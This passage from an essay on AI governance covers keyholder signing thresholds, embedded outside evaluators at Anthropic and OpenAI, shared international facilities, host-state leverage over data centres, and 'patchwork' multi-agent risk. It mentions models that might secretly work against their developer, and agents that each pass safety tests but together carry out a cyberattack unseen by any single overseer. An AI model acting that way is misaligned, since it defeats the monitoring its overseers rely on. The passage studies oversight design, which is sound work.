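| Holders | Disaster if *f* is 1% (weak defences) | Disaster if *f* is 0.01% (strong defences) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.50% |

Fifty holders are far more dangerous than one if defences are weak, but ten times safer if defences are strong. A single holder would be the safest choice if defences were weak and the chance of abuse were 0.5 per cent instead of 5.

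All these figures are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably because there are no similar past events to learn from. The model also understates the risk of giving control to a small group, since two holders could conspire, and rivals might race each other instead of keeping each other in check.

### Several keyholders for one site

An operator can keep its machines at one site and still divide the authority over them. For example, it might require three of five keyholders to sign before anyone can start a training run or decrypt a model's weights. Control of a licence server's signing key can be divided in the same way.

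The number of signatures should depend on what they authorise. If each keyholder independently has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three of the five are corrupt is about 0.12 per cent. Requiring all five signatures would reduce the chance of a corrupt approval to less than one in a million. But if each keyholder also had a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable, the site would fail to get all five signatures 23 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable for a training run that can wait a week, but not for a service that hospitals use.

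An emergency stop should need fewer signatures. If any keyholder can stop the site, one honest person can end a dangerous run, though one dishonest or mistaken person can also cause an outage. A reasonable compromise is to let any keyholder stop the work for a day and require three signatures to keep it stopped.

These calculations assume that the keyholders are independent. Five officials who answer to the same president are much closer to one keyholder than to five, and so are five employees who would all lose their jobs if they refused to sign. A keyholder also needs enough information to recognise a dangerous request, which takes technical staff and access to the site.

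### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express, these evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

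By mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly if it considers a redaction unjustified.

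METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several developers, and the companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it. METR has also shown that it is willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model gave little information about the overall risk. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

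Anthropic compares its use of embedded evaluators to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, while bank examiners work for an authority that the bank didn't choose and can't dismiss. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

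OpenAI has given evaluators less access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run at first |
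| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may require Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't require it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

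Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they don't fulfil Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although such checks were the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. OpenAI's own staff failed to connect the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, and an outsider who can read only selected records from one training run is unlikely to do better.

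Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, evaluators may find it harder to learn about problems that don't appear in the files they receive.

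Even the evaluator with the best access can only observe and publish its findings, while the developer decides whether to stop a model. METR also can't see how people outside Anthropic use the company's models, because Anthropic excludes customer data from METR's access. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it.

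The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei had himself called in June for compulsory outside testing and for a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. He based the proposal on aircraft regulation. Such an agency would have the power that evaluators lack, but a president could misuse that power to punish a developer. Requiring the agency to publish its evidence and letting a court review its orders quickly would reduce that risk. The June suspension of two Anthropic models involved neither safeguard.

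### International staff and foreign hosts

Several governments could share a facility by putting their own people in it. A foreign engineer who works there every day would probably notice more than an inspector who visits twice a year. If the host government expelled the foreign staff, the other governments would at least know that something had changed.

Uranium enrichment is a precedent for shared control. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the enrichment company Urenco in the early 1970s and have jointly supervised it since. In the same decade, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Shared staffing made it harder for any one government to misuse the plants secretly, but it didn't prevent theft. An AI facility could let foreign staff monitor the work and stop it without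 giving them access to the weights.

The Urenco governments were allies, but the United States and China would probably suspect each other's staff of spying, and might agree only to inspectors with limited access. They might also disagree about when to use a stop switch.

Commercial data centres abroad also divide power, though less deliberately. One company runs the machines, but the host state controls the land, the electricity supply, the police and the courts. The state can order local staff to hand over stored conversations. The company can limit this by encrypting the data and keeping the keys in another country, but the state can still cut the power or threaten to arrest employees.

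The host's leverage depends on how much spare capacity the company has elsewhere. Suppose a company has 40 per cent of its capacity in one country and needs 80 per cent of its total capacity to meet demand. If the host shuts those sites, the remaining 60 per cent can serve only three-quarters of the demand. The five-gigawatt campus planned in the UAE would have about four times the power of Colossus 2. A company that relied on a site of that size couldn't replace it quickly, and might give the host a say in which customers it served or what its model refused to do.

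The host government can stop the service but has little power to keep it running. It can't make the company send new versions of the model or renew a decryption key. If the company's home government orders it to withdraw a model, as the American government did in June, the host can seize the building but probably can't restore the service. Either government could therefore cut off users in the host country, and neither alone could guarantee their access.

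### Danger from many agents together

Most of these proposals assume that overseers know which model or site to watch. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind question this in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They point out that researchers have designed most safety methods for a single powerful system, and argue that general intelligence may first emerge from many less capable agents working together, which they call a "patchwork" AGI.

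The agents could form a group, as people do in a company, or trade in a market, where prices convey information that no single participant has. One commercial reason to expect such arrangements is that a specialised model may be cheaper to run than one that can do everything.

Suppose one company's agent finds weaknesses in software, another's writes programs and a third's rents computers. Each agent might pass its own safety tests, because all three tasks are ordinary work, but together they could carry out a cyberattack. Each developer would see only one part of it, and an inspector who checked the three models separately would find nothing wrong.

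Testing combinations of agents is difficult because a group of 1,000 has 499,500 possible pairs, before counting larger groups or the orders in which agents might act. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a whole system to several agents adds sources of variation to the results.

Safety checks could also put careful developers at a disadvantage. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that strict certification may make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose less safe agents. A marketplace for agents could prevent this by admitting only certified ones, but the excluded agents might trade elsewhere.

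The patchwork argument weakens both positions. A treaty that limits the size of training runs wouldn't stop people from combining thousands of permitted models. With many independent developers, no single one could control everything, but nobody could see the whole either. Even a single company can miss what its agents do together, as OpenAI did in July.

Overseers of agents from different companies would have to watch the places where the agents meet, such as marketplaces, payment systems and shared message boards. The operators of these services could look for sudden changes, such as hundreds of agents buying computing power for the same unknown customer. They could not see agents that dealt with one another directly or inside a private network. An overseer with access to every marketplace would learn a lot about ordinary business, and would need oversight too.
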